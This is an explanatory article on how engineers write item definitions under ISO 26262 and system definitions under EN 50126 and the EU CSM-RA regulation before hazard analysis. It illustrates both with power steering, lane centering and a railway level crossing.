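# Item Definition in ISO 26262 and System Definition in EN 50126 as the Scope of Hazard Analysis

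## What an item or system definition is and when it is written

An item definition is a document that describes what car engineers are about to assess for safety under ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers what the item does, which parts belong to it, what it connects to, and the conditions in which people will use it. Railway engineers who work to the European standard EN 50126 write a counterpart, the system definition. In both industries, engineers write the definition before they list any hazards, and the hazards they later find and rate depend on what the definition contains.

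Electric power steering shows why an item definition has to be written down. In an ordinary car with this system, a motor adds torque to the driver's effort, and the steering column carries the combined force to the road wheels. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, published an assessment that covers only such a system. If an electronic fault shuts the motor off, the steering becomes heavy, but the driver still has a mechanical link to the road wheels and can keep the car in its lane in most situations.

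The same power steering can also be used in a car with automated lane centering. Cameras detect the lane markings, and a control module works out a path between them and commands the steering to follow it, so the power steering now carries out another system's commands. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) examined how this affects the earlier analysis. At the lower levels of automation, the driver must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale, the driver may stop watching while the system is engaged, so if the steering motor cuts out, nobody steers the car for some seconds. Brewer and colleagues concluded that steering which falls back to manual control after a single electronic fault may not be good enough for a car that must keep driving safely while it hands control to a person.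 They also found that the same hazard can warrant a different rating at a different level of automation.

The two cars have the same motor, gears and fault, so an engineer told only to "assess the power steering" cannot tell which of the two analyses to carry out.

Smaller choices about which features to include also affect the hazard analysis. The generic power steering that Brewer and colleagues described had two features that many cars lack. Active steering changes the steering ratio with speed and can steer without the driver, for instance to compensate for a crosswind, and four-wheel steering turns the rear wheels too. The analysts have to ask what happens if the rear wheels turn the wrong way only because the description includes four-wheel steering. For the brakes, they left out regenerative braking, which recovers energy as the car slows, and brake-by-wire, which replaces the direct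 hydraulic action of the pedal with an electrical signal.

### The basic terms

An assessment under ISO 26262 covers an item, which is a system or combination of systems that implements a function at the vehicle level. EN 50126 uses a looser term, the system under consideration, which can be anything from a complete railway to a single component, or a change to one of these.

Engineers draw a boundary between the item or system they are assessing and the environment in which it works. Anything that crosses the boundary does so through an interface. For power steering, the inputs that cross it include the torque from the driver's hands and the signal that reports the car's speed. In the car with lane centering, they also include the steering command from the control module. That command can be wrong, late or missing, and each possibility needs analysis. Engineers assessing the steering of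 a car without lane centering have no reason to consider these faults.

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering concerned with harm from the malfunction of electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the item definition, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. It excludes electric shock, fire, smoke, toxicity and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. It therefore covers a battery fire caused by a failed charging controller, but leaves one caused by a collision crushing the battery to other standards. It also excludes nominal performance, such as when a lane camera works exactly as designed but mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking.

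A hazard is a potential source of harm. Unwanted steering is a hazard even on an empty road, where the car may drift across a lane and hurt nobody. The definition of harm depends on the standard. *Railway applications* (2024), an amendment to EN 50126 from CENELEC, the European committee that maintains it, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of how often a loss occurs and how severe it is. For railway engineers, risk is broader than safety because it also covers losses of punctuality, passenger comfort or maintenance effort.

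An integrity level expresses how much engineers must do to keep a malfunction from causing harm. In the car industry this is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers assign it during the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the step that follows the item definition. For each hazard they consider the driving situations in which it could occur and judge three things: the severity of the injuries (S), the exposure, meaning how common the situation is (E), and the controllability, meaning how well the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm (C). ISO gives a table that turns the three classes into a letter, and the table comes down to an addition:

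| S + E + C | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM stands for quality management and means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The addition applies to classes from 1 upwards, but each scale also has or can have a class 0, for example for situations too improbable to matter. If a malfunction could kill (S3) in a situation that drivers meet all the time (E4), but drivers can simply control it (C1), the sum is 8 and the rating is B. If they can hardly control it at all (C3), the rating is D. So a sentence in the item definition about whether a driver will be watching the road can change a hazard's rating from B to D. For Levels 4 and 5, where some proposed vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance on controllability in ISO 26262 and chose the most conservative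 class, C3.

Railway engineers use safety integrity levels 1 to 4, each tied to a tolerable failure rate. CENELEC calls the category below level 1 basic integrity. It applies to functions that do not affect safety, and to safety-related functions with a tolerable rate of one failure per 100,000 hours or higher.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers state that use and environment in the item or system definition. Evidence that a steering system is safe with an attentive driver does little to show that it is safe in a car that drives itself.

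### Its place in the life cycle

Both standards organize safety work as a life cycle, a sequence of phases that begins with an idea for a product and ends when the last unit goes out of service.

In ISO 26262, the item definition is the first step of the concept phase, described in Part 3. Clause 5 covers the item definition, clause 6 the HARA, and clause 7 the functional safety concept, in which engineers specify how the item will meet its safety goals. The item definition takes up about one page of the 2018 text and the HARA about seven, but engineers need the item definition before they can start the HARA.

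Engineers can carry out the concept phase before they know the details of the design. They describe functions, such as "assist the driver's steering", and leave open which motor or processor will perform them. Brewer and colleagues began their process this way. They identified the system boundary, documented how the system works, drew block diagrams, and recorded every assumption about its operation or configuration. They then looked for hazards by asking how each function could go wrong.

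Each hazard that matters leads to a safety goal, which is a requirement on the whole vehicle and takes the ASIL of its hazard. A goal that covers several hazards takes the highest of their ASILs. Engineers then derive system and component requirements from the goals. If the definition omits a function, the analysis identifies no hazards for it, so it gets no goal or requirement. The omission is hard to notice later by checking the requirements against the goals.

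EN 50126 has a longer sequence. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the current edition of Part 1, divides the life of a railway system into twelve phases:

1. concept
2. system definition and operational context
3. risk analysis and evaluation
4. specification of system requirements
5. architecture and apportionment of system requirements
6. design and implementation
7. manufacture
8. integration
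9. system validation
10. system acceptance
11. operation, maintenance and performance monitoring
12. decommissioning

As with cars, railway engineers define the system and where it will run before they analyse its risks. The railway definition has more readers, though, because EN 50126 covers reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS) together. People who plan maintenance or estimate delays work from the same definition as those who look for hazards.

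A railway project can also contain several nested system definitions. EN 50126 applies at every level of a railway, from the complete system down to components. A new signalling installation may therefore go through one life cycle while the equipment inside it goes through another. Engineers have to define the boundary again at each level, because what is environment for the equipment can be part of the system when they assess the whole installation.

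### Who writes it and who uses it

ISO 26262 defines an item at the vehicle level, so the carmaker usually writes the item definition, often with the supplier that will build the system. The HARA team uses it first, followed by the engineers who write the functional safety concept, the people who test whether the finished vehicle meets its safety goals, and whoever reviews the work.

For the NHTSA research, Brewer and colleagues described generic systems based on common designs, not a particular carmaker's product. This is one reason they had to record their assumptions so carefully. A manufacturer that wants to use their results first has to check whether its own steering system matches what they described.

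CENELEC addresses EN 50126 to railway duty holders and railway suppliers. A duty holder is an organisation responsible for running all or part of a railway, such as the company that manages the track. It usually knows the operational context best, including the traffic, the rules that drivers and signallers follow, and the neighbouring systems, while the supplier knows the equipment. Which of them drafts the system definition depends on the project and the contract, but both have to be able to work from it. Either can easily make mistakes about what the other knows better, as when a supplier who has never seen the line describes how it operates.

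People can also be part of what the document describes. CENELEC's amendment defines a function as a specified action or activity that technical means, people or both together can perform, and that has a defined output in response to a defined input. A signaller who gives a driver permission to pass a failed signal therefore performs a function, and the engineers have to decide whether the signaller is inside the system boundary.

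### From IEC 61508 to the current editions

Both standards derive from IEC 61508, a cross-industry functional safety standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in the late 1990s. Its life cycle starts with the concept, then the overall scope definition, then the hazard and risk analysis. The first three phases of EN 50126 have the same order and almost the same wording, and the item definition serves as the scope step in ISO 26262.

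The railway standard EN 50126 appeared in 1999, and CENELEC replaced it with the present edition in October 2017. An amendment published in November 2024 revises several definitions, including those of risk, function and safety-related application conditions, which are the conditions that must be met to integrate and operate a system safely. CENELEC gave its member countries until the end of November 2025 to adopt the amendment and until the end of November 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

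IEC 62278 is the counterpart of EN 50126 outside Europe. Its new Part 1, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), derives from the 2017 text of EN 50126 and has the same twelve phases. Together with a second part, it replaces the 2002 edition. The significant changes IEC lists include a clause on the safety case and an annex on system definition, with guidance on how to break a system down into functions and where its boundaries lie.

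ISO 26262 came later, with a first edition in 2011 that applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second edition, published in December 2018 and still in force, added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, but not mopeds.

A third edition is being prepared. ISO decided in July 2024 to revise Part 3, and *Road vehicles*, an entry in the project list of the German standards institute DIN, gives October 2024 as the start of the work. The entry also changes the part's title from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". This suggests that Part 3 may come to cover more than the early conceptual work, though a working title can change before publication.

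Other parts have moved further. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, on hardware, became a Draft International Standard (DIS), the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment, and its twelve-week ballot opened on 14 October 2026. Ballots on ISO's Parts 8 and 10 opened the same day, and BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, the British committee's list of work, shows Parts 7, 8 and 9 open for public comment from that date. Part 3 was still a working draft in April 2026. It may well have gone to ballot with the others, since the parts refer to one another constantly, but that is a guess, and DIN gives no publication date for it. The Part 5 ballot closes in early January 2027, and ISO must then deal with the comments, so car engineers will go on writing item definitions to the 2018 text for some time.

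## Writing an automotive item definition

Clause 5 of ISO 26262-3 has no prerequisites, so an engineer can begin it with only a product idea. ISO suggests consulting any existing material, such as a project sketch, patents, early trial results or documents from a predecessor. The engineer then works through two lists, one in subclause 5.4.1 on what the item should do and in what conditions, and one in 5.4.2 on where the item ends and what it exchanges with the rest of the car.

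Both lists, thirteen entries in total, appear in full in the first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011). The foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) lists the main changes in the current edition, including more detailed objectives, a larger vocabulary and a general restructuring. None of the listed changes concerns the item definition in particular, and the clause kept its number and headings. ISO dropped the clause that followed it in 2011, in which engineers decided whether an item was new or modified, so the hazard analysis now comes directly after the item definition. ISO may also have reworded individual entries. The 2011 lists are a good guide to what goes into an item definition, but anyone who claims compliance today has to work from the 2018 text.

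### Item, system and element

In ISO's vocabulary, a system links at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves something). An element is any part of an item, from a whole system down to a piece of software. A component is an element smaller than a system, such as a microcontroller, the example in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018).

An item has to implement a function at the vehicle level, meaning something that the car as a whole does. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), a guideline to the other parts, uses the airbag as an example. The airbag system can be an item because it inflates a cushion in a crash, which is a function of the vehicle. Its accelerometers are elements of that item, because measuring acceleration is not a vehicle-level function. The engineers in the example later choose two independent accelerometers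 with different orientations, and two firing circuits, so that the airbag does not inflate without a crash. They can leave these choices out of the item definition, because they have no reason to add a second accelerometer before the hazard analysis.

The same guideline explains why car engineers cannot define only the protective part of a system. IEC 61508, the cross-industry parent standard, starts from equipment such as an industrial plant, which may have a separate protection system. In a car, engineers cannot always separate control from protection, because safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave. Faulty steering is dangerous in itself, so the item definition has to describe how the steering normally works.

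### How large to draw the item

An item can be one system or several, so engineers first decide which systems to include. For steering, the item could be the power steering alone, the power steering and lane centering, or every system that can change the car's direction, including the brakes.

A narrow item is easier to analyse. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, lists 27 functions, and the analysts have to ask how each could go wrong. Analysing how the functions affect one another as well would mean considering 351 pairs, and adding a second system with as many functions would raise that to 1,431. The study covers only single faults, and its report is still 454 pages long.

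A narrow item also suits the way companies divide the work. A supplier can describe its own steering system with some authority, and the carmaker can use that description in several cars. Steering takes commands from lane centering, parking assistance, stability control and emergency steering. An engineer who included all of these in the item would have to revisit the definition whenever one of them changed.

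The main argument for a wide item is that systems interact. The power steering that Becker and colleagues described can help to correct a car that starts to slide. Stability control can also help by using the brakes, and an active differential can help by shifting drive torque between the wheels. The three systems have to coordinate, because their combined effect can be wrong even if each responds sensibly to what it measures. If they are three separate items, each team may conclude that its own system works. ISO 26262 covers interactions between systems, so someone has to analyse them, and a wide item makes clear who is responsible.

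Backup systems are another reason to define the item more broadly. Brewer and colleagues expected that future lane centering systems might use the brakes or the active differential to keep a car in its lane after the steering fails. Engineers who include only the steering in the item cannot take credit for this backup, because the brakes and differential are outside the item.

For the NHTSA project, researchers defined lane centering, power steering, steer-by-wire and hydraulic braking separately. Brewer and colleagues then compared the results, which led to their warning about steering that falls back to manual control. The approach worked partly because one research centre did all four studies. In a commercial project, the steering and the lane centering may come from different suppliers, and only the carmaker sees both. Narrow items seem the sensible default for conventional cars, as long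 as the carmaker compares the results for each item. A wide item is easier to justify when two systems back each other up or when no driver is ready to step in.

### What the item does and in what conditions

Becker and colleagues did not arrange their description by ISO's lettered entries, but most of it fits them.

The first entry in 5.4.1 is the functional concept: the purpose of the item, its functions, and its operating modes and states. Some of the 27 steering functions are obviously important, such as sensing the torque on the steering wheel or turning the road wheels far enough to follow the intended path. Others have more to do with comfort or cost, such as limiting tire wear, keeping road noise out of the cabin and letting the driver adjust the height of the wheel. ISO 26262 also calls for this kind of information, on the grounds that engineers can tell which requirements are safety-related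 only after they have safety goals and ASILs. An engineer who left out the comfort and cost functions would be guessing the result of the hazard analysis.

The list can also have gaps. Becker and colleagues left the tightest turning circle "to be determined", which is reasonable for a generic design. A carmaker would have to fill in the figure before relying on the list.

The operating modes take more care, because the same parts behave differently in each:

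- At low speed, the motor adds torque to make the car more responsive. At higher speed it may push against the driver's input, which makes the steering steadier.
- The rear wheels turn opposite to the front wheels at low speed and in the same direction at high speed. Under heavy braking they may both point slightly inward.
- When the ignition is off, a lock may hold the steering wheel as protection against theft.
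- After a fault, the system may fall back to plain mechanical steering.

A definition that lists these modes also has to state what triggers the change between them. Becker and colleagues found that Bosch's design used a threshold of about 62 mph for active steering and BMW's about 75 mph. At 70 mph, the motor may therefore be working against the driver's hands in one car and with them in another. An engineer who reads only "the motor assists the driver" will miss faults that matter in the car where the motor opposes the driver.

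The item definition also states operational and environmental constraints. The steering study covers light vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Becker and colleagues assumed that the tires can grip the road, that the driver is neither impaired nor distracted, and that the front wheels always turn in the same direction because a rack connects them. They set no limit on how far the rear wheels may turn. Beside each main assumption, they noted what follows if it does not hold. If the motor sits on the rack instead of the steering column, the block diagram changes but the safety requirements still apply. If the front wheels can steer independently, engineers need to do more analysis. ISO's lists do not include these notes, but the notes save the next reader from working out which results still apply.

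For the entry on legal requirements, Becker and colleagues found only two US federal standards on steering systems. Both are meant to protect occupants from parts of the steering system in a crash, and neither sets a minimum performance for steering. They therefore took much of their scope from a UN Economic Commission for Europe regulation that divides steering equipment into the control, the transmission, the steered wheels and the energy supply. Their scope ends where the steering forces reach the road wheels, and leaves out what happens between tire and road.

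Two further entries cover the behaviour of similar items, such as the Bosch and BMW thresholds, and the behaviour that engineers assume of their own item. The second entry includes, for example, how the item responds when the driver and the stability control make conflicting requests. In the generic design, the control module weighs both requests, chooses a heading that suits the state of the car, and can move the wheels without any input from the driver. Unless engineers record this, they cannot tell whether a wheel that moves by itself is a fault.

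The last entry in 5.4.1 covers the possible consequences when the item falls short, including known failures and hazards. ISO adds that this can include incidents with similar items. Becker and colleagues searched US crash data, recalls and complaints from vehicle owners. A team starting today would also find a case reported by Quartz (2026). NHTSA closed its analysis of lost power steering in about 376,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2023 model year. Owners had complained about unexpectedly heavy steering, and Tesla recalled the cars in early 2025. It corrected the fault with a remote software update aimed at voltage irregularities and mechanical stress on circuit-board components. The extra steering effort was greatest in low-speed manoeuvres, where a driver depends most on the motor. The team could record both known causes and would have a reason to include parking among its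 operating scenarios.

### Where the item ends

In 5.4.2, engineers name the elements of the item. For the generic power steering these include:

- the steering wheel, steering column, and rack and pinion
- the sensors that measure the torque on the steering wheel and its angle
- the electronic control module and the software for active steering
- the power-assist motor and the gears that combine its torque with the driver's
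- the motors and position sensor for the rear wheels
- the wiring and data connections between these parts

Several of these elements are purely mechanical. ISO's notes allow elements of other technologies, and analyzing the motor would make little sense without the column it turns.

The remaining entries concern the surroundings: the effects of the item on other items, its interactions with them, and the functions that each side requires of the other. Becker and colleagues drew a block diagram with a dashed line around the steering. These are the main exchanges across that line:

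| Neighbour | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|
| Driver | Torque on the steering wheel; resistance and road vibration in return |
| Braking and stability control | Vehicle speed, brake pedal position, road friction, steering requests, coordination of stability corrections |
| Lane centering and similar systems | Steering requests, and a braking command that tells the rear wheels to point inward |
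| Active differential | Coordination of stability corrections |
| Other vehicle sensors | Engine speed, sideways acceleration, and how fast the car is rotating |
| Ignition | 12-volt power and the steering wheel lock |
| Instrument panel | The signal that turns the steering warning light on or off |

Becker and colleagues treated every neighbouring system as a black box that works properly. They analysed how the steering carries out a request from lane centering, but assumed that the request was correct. They also left out the failure of a warning light to come on.

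An analysis of a single system could never end without some assumption of this kind, but another team may make the same assumption in reverse. For example, the braking module calculates the vehicle speed, which the steering uses to decide whether to add or subtract torque. If the braking engineers think only the dashboard uses this value, they may give it little protection, while the steering engineers assume it is correct. ISO's entries can help catch this. Whatever the steering definition lists as required from the brakes should appear in the brake definition as required by the steering, and the carmaker can compare the two. Becker and colleagues also wrote safety requirements for the neighbouring systems, so that other teams have specific requirements to meet.

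The researchers closed the gap for lane centering with a separate assessment. A carmaker that bought a steering system with this definition and never analysed lane centering would have no analysis of wrong steering commands.

Engineers also record which element performs which function. Becker and colleagues placed four-wheel steering in the same control module as the power assistance. In some cars it has its own module, and then communication between the two modules can fail too. The steering module may also do unrelated jobs, such as checking the vehicle speed against the engine speed. The researchers left these out of scope, so the item did not include everything the module does.

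The final entry lists the operating scenarios that affect how the item works. For this steering system they would include parking at walking pace, changing lanes at high speed while the rear wheels steer in the same direction as the front ones, and braking hard on a road that is slippery under one side of the car. Engineers later develop these scenarios into the driving situations in which they rate hazards.

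### The operational design domain

When a person drives the car, engineers can define the operating conditions fairly loosely and assume almost any public road, because the driver decides whether fog or ice makes it unwise to continue. When an automated function drives, engineers have to specify in advance the conditions it is designed for, including road types, speeds, weather and time of day. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD).

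An ODD matters most at automation Levels 3 and 4. In the version of the levels that Brewer and colleagues used, a Level 3 system can do all of the driving in some circumstances and a Level 4 system in certain conditions, and the ODD specifies what these are. A Level 5 system can do all of the driving in all conditions. The term does not appear in the 2011 lists of clause 5, but an ODD supplies much of what ISO 26262 calls for under operational constraints in 5.4.1 and operating scenarios in 5.4.2.

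Most lane centering systems on the market when Brewer and colleagues wrote found the lane with cameras, and some might add radar, lidar, maps or satellite positioning. The item definition for such a system might limit it to divided highways with painted lines on both sides, at up to 80 mph, with no snow on the road. Each limit should have a reason in the design. If the team removes the map to save money, it may have to limit the system to fewer roads.

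The limits also create new functions. A car whose item definition excludes snow can still encounter it. Either the car detects snow and hands over or stops, in which case snow detection belongs in the functional concept, or the driver has to notice it, in which case the team is making an assumption about people. The car must also recognise the end of its domain early enough to hand over. If a Level 3 driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 70 mph covers about 310 metres in that time, so it has to know at least that far ahead that the highway is ending. A camera that follows lane markings may not see that far, so the team may need the map after all.

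Assumptions about drivers need particular scrutiny. Brewer and colleagues noted that, according to human factors research, a Level 2 driver may not always be ready to take over at once, so they assessed lane centering once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one, treating inattention as foreseeable misuse. *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems*, a set of safety guidelines for cars that steer electronically, has a narrower scope, covering manual driving but excluding automated steering and hands-free misuse. That boundary is workable for a steering guideline, but a carmaker that adds lane centering to such a car needs to cover the excluded cases in another definition.

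Engineers also have to decide how finely to describe the domain. Lindland (2023), in *ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 3)*, a trade article that draws on his own forthcoming book, treats the choice of representative road segments as a separate body of knowledge. NHTSA's researchers took a related approach to testing and identified operational design domains for automated driving systems, along with the manoeuvres the systems must perform, according to a summary on NHTSA's *Research & Evaluation* page. Using more segments requires more analysis, but a broad term such as "highway" also covers tunnels, toll plazas and roadworks with conflicting lane markings.

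## Writing a railway system definition

Railway engineers write the system definition in phase 2 of the EN 50126 life cycle, "System definition and operational context". The phase takes up about four pages in the IEC edition of *Railway Applications*, compared with one for the item definition in ISO 26262. Much of the difference probably comes from the operational context, because a railway definition has to describe the equipment as well as the staff who run and maintain the system, the procedures they follow and the other organisations whose work affects it.

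EU law also lists what a system definition must address, and Britain kept the same list after leaving the EU. One document can satisfy both EN 50126 and the law.

### What phase 2 produces

Metrolinx's *System Definition* (2023) describes in practical terms what phase 2 involves. Metrolinx, the Ontario government agency responsible for public transport in the Toronto region, uses EN 50126-1 as the parent standard for its own rules. Anyone who makes a technical or operational change to its railway, or changes how staff maintain it, has to write a system definition. Like-for-like replacement of a part is exempt.

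The definition describes the system's main characteristics and functions, its boundary and interfaces, the inputs it needs and the outputs others can expect from it. Engineers use the definition to write the safety plan and the reliability, availability and maintainability plan. Metrolinx recommends clear diagrams that break the system into blocks, so that people in a hazard workshop can work through them and check whether they have missed anything.

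Engineers describe the operational context by recording the system's modes of operation, the limits that existing infrastructure imposes, the conditions in which staff operate and maintain the system, the support it needs, and past experience with similar systems.

Maintenance conditions matter because equipment that is waiting for repair can still affect safety. Suppose a level crossing has full barriers that close the whole road and a radar that checks for vehicles trapped between them. When the radar fails, trains may have to approach the crossing slowly until a technician repairs the radar. Two crossings with the same equipment and failure rate can have different risks because their repair times differ. If the repair takes four hours at a remote site and one hour near a depot, the remote crossing spends four times as long in this state.

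### Structuring the system and naming the parties

The 2012 draft of Part 2 of *Railway Applications* had a clause of guidance on how to structure a system. CENELEC stopped work on that draft in 2014 because it could not have a text ready in time for the vote, and the Part 2 it published in 2017 has no such clause. In the IEC edition, guidance under almost the same headings is in an annex to Part 1. The annex is informative, so engineers may structure their systems in another way.

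The annex starts with a list of functions, which engineers then break down into smaller ones. For the level crossing, one function would be to confirm that the road between the barriers is clear. This breaks down into detecting an object, deciding whether it is large enough to matter, and reporting it to the signalling system. Each of these can fail differently. An engineer who began with a list of parts would have listed the radar and might have overlooked the decision about size.

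The next step is to name the parties and stakeholders and settle who is responsible for what. At the crossing, these would include the company that manages the track, the train operators, the road authority, the maintenance contractor and the suppliers of the barriers and the radar. The road authority is easy to forget because it is not a railway organisation, but it may put traffic lights 50 metres beyond the crossing, and the queue could reach back across the track.

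### The hourglass model

Part 2 of *Railway Applications*, which CENELEC confirmed in May 2026 after a review, contains a simplified picture of the life cycle called the hourglass model. It separates the operator's work from the supplier's:

1. In the risk assessment (phases 1 to 3), the railway duty holder defines the system, identifies hazards, works out their consequences and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
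2. The result (phase 4) is a set of safety requirements, which the duty holder passes to the supplier with the list of hazards. This is the neck of the hourglass.
3. In hazard control (phases 5 to 9), the supplier looks for the causes of those hazards inside its equipment, designs measures against them and demonstrates that the equipment meets the requirements.
4. If the supplier finds a new hazard, or needs a new operating rule or an extra safety measure outside the equipment, the work goes back to the risk assessment.

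At the level crossing, the duty holder would identify the hazard that the barriers are open when a train arrives, and set a limit on how often this may happen. The supplier would then look for causes, such as a failed power supply or an error in the controller's software. If the supplier found that heavy snow could blind the radar, it might propose that a member of staff watch the crossing during snowstorms. The duty holder would then have to reconsider the risk, because the crossing's safety would depend on a person who was not in the original system definition.

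The duty holder is therefore responsible for the system definition on which the risk assessment is based. CENELEC advises the duty holder to treat the new system as a black box where possible and to look for hazards only at its boundary. The supplier also needs to define its own equipment, because the system definition is the first of the six parts of a safety case. Where several suppliers work on different systems, the duty holder has to organise the overall hazard control.

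CENELEC expects this division to reduce complexity and make clear who is responsible for what. It also lets the supplier concentrate on technical causes, on the grounds that the duty holder has already dealt with human factors, operating rules and general maintenance. This saves work, but the supplier can then miss a mistake by the duty holder. If the duty holder forgets that technicians can raise the barriers by hand, the supplier has no requirement covering this and little reason to ask about it.

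CENELEC allows a duty holder that lacks the staff for the risk assessment to contract it out, including to a supplier, as long as the contractor has documented competence in the whole operational context. The duty holder should still accept the results. Metrolinx goes further and makes the private company that holds the contract for a project responsible for producing the system definition, even if the company delegates the writing. A Metrolinx review panel has to endorse the definition. The company may therefore be working on both the risk assessment and hazard control sides of the hourglass model, so the panel needs to know the railway well enough to notice what the company has left out.

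### The legal list in CSM-RA

The legal list is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets out the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment (CSM-RA). Its duties fall on the proposer, the organisation that wants to change the railway. The proposer may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager, an organisation in charge of maintenance or, in some cases, a manufacturer. If the change is significant, the proposer has to start its risk management from a system definition. Under Annex I, point 2.1.2, this must address at least:

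- the system's objective, or intended purpose
- its functions and elements, where relevant, including human, technical and operational elements
- its boundary, including other systems that interact with it
- its physical interfaces with those systems, and its functional inputs and outputs
- its environment, for example heat, shocks, vibration, electromagnetic interference and operational use
- the existing safety measures and, after the necessary iterations, the safety requirements that the risk assessment identifies
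- the assumptions that determine the limits of the risk assessment

The second entry raises the question of whether people are part of the system. The Commission defines a technical system as a product or set of products, excluding human operators and their actions. CENELEC uses the same definition in the hourglass model, where both operation and maintenance lie outside the technical system. In the regulation's wider sense, however, a system is any part of the railway that undergoes a change, including an operational or organisational one. If a railway changes how station staff signal that a train may depart, and buys no equipment, the system consists mainly of people and rules.

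The British rail regulator's guide, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024), places operational rules, procedures and staff competence in the system's environment. It also repeats the list in British law, which includes human and operational elements. The two classifications are compatible if engineers treat tasks that the project is designing as elements, and the existing rules and training that it relies on as environment. Either way, the system definition must include this information. Its classification matters because engineers look for the causes of failures inside the boundary but usually make assumptions about what lies outside.

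Another reason a purely technical definition is often too narrow is that new equipment can change the operating rules. The Office of Rail and Road gives the example of a line that replaces its fixed trackside markers with signalling displayed in the driver's cab. The proposer has to assess the new equipment and the new rules together.

A proposer cannot avoid responsibility by drawing the system boundary tightly, because point 1.2.7 of Annex I requires the risk management to cover both the system and its integration into the whole railway. ISO's list for the item definition also calls for interactions with other items, but the regulation makes one named organisation responsible for them. The European Union Agency for Railways published a non-binding *Clarification note on safe integration* (2020) to explain the subject further.

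Interfaces in CSM-RA are also organisational. The Commission defines them as the points where different rail organisations work together to manage risks, at any time in the system's life. The organisations on either side must jointly identify the hazards at an interface. An organisation can transfer a hazard to another that is better able to control it, if the other agrees. If they cannot agree, the proposer must find a solution.

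The wording of a definition also affects how much work the proposer can save. The proposer can show that a risk is acceptable by comparing the system with a similar one that has a good safety record, but only if the two have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. An assessment body in another EU country must accept an earlier assessment of the same system if the functional, operational and environmental conditions are also the same. A definition that describes the environment as "normal railway conditions" is of little use for either comparison.

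The Commission amended the regulation in 2015 to harmonise design targets for technical systems but did not change the list in point 2.1.2. The consolidated text from that year refers to the 2008 directive on railway interoperability, which the EU recast in 2016, so a project team should follow those references through to the 2016 directive and check for further amendments.

British engineers can also turn to RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, for advice on filling in the list. RSSB first covered the subject in *Guidance on System Definition* (2014), which advised separately on a definition that supports hazard identification and on a final definition. An appendix gave an example of a preliminary definition and of a full one. RSSB withdrew the guide in December 2017 and moved the subject into a part of its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*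 (2017). It has since updated the legal references in that volume without materially changing the guidance.

### Filling in the fields

Metrolinx requires nine sections in a system definition. They cover most of the CSM-RA list and add several subjects from EN 50126. The level crossing example shows what an engineer might write in each section.

The section on project goals and purpose states the goal, which for the crossing is to stop road users from driving around the half-barriers. It also contains the mission profile, which describes what the system has to do over its life. For a crossing, the profile would give the number of trains and road vehicles per day and the expected years of service.

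**General description of the system.** Metrolinx requires diagrams of the planned configuration and any existing one. The description also includes the scope of work and its effects on related projects. For example, if a crossing needs 60 seconds between detecting a train and its arrival, and another team is raising the line speed from 120 to 160 km/h, the detection point has to move from 2,000 metres away to about 2,670 metres. An engineer unaware of the other project would put the detector too close to the crossing. The scope of work also includes the conclusion about whether the change is significant under CMREA, a Canadian counterpart of the EU method.

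**System functions and constituent subsystems.** The functions include warning road users, lowering the barriers, confirming that the road is clear and raising the barriers again. The subsystems include the barrier machines, radar, warning lights and controller. Metrolinx also asks for the system's long-term operating strategy, lifetime and logistics, including whether the manufacturer will still sell spare radars in fifteen years.

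**Boundaries and interfaces.** Metrolinx lists seven kinds:

| Kind of interface or boundary | Possible entry for the level crossing |
|---|---|
| Other projects and systems | The line-speed project |
| Physical and geographical limits | The track and road between the two stop lines |
| People and processes | Signallers, technicians and the procedure for a failed barrier |
| Technology | The signalling equipment, power supply and control desk |
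| Physical environment | Snow, road salt and vibration from passing trains |
| Organisations | The track company, suppliers and road authority |
| Internal and external stakeholders | Drivers, pedestrians and people who live nearby |

If the description includes no human activities, the team has to explain why. This is useful because a blank entry could mean either that the team found none or that it never looked.

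**Operational and maintenance requirements.** Engineers describe the modes of operation, including failures. At the crossing, they would state what signallers tell train drivers when the radar fails, who may raise a barrier by hand, what training those people need and how long the job takes. A definition that covered only normal operation would leave out the hours when staff control the crossing by hand. Engineers would also describe the effects on staff, passengers and the public, or explain why there are none. The Office of Rail and Road likewise calls for the definition to cover normal, degraded and emergency modes.

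The environment entries could include the temperature range, the lighting at night, and low winter sun that makes the warning lights hard to see.

**Safety measures and requirements.** The team records existing and planned safety measures, along with requirements from contracts, regulations and standards, and describes how it will identify and manage further measures and requirements. The existing warning lights would appear here. British guidance suggests describing how the system is built and how it behaves before adding existing measures.

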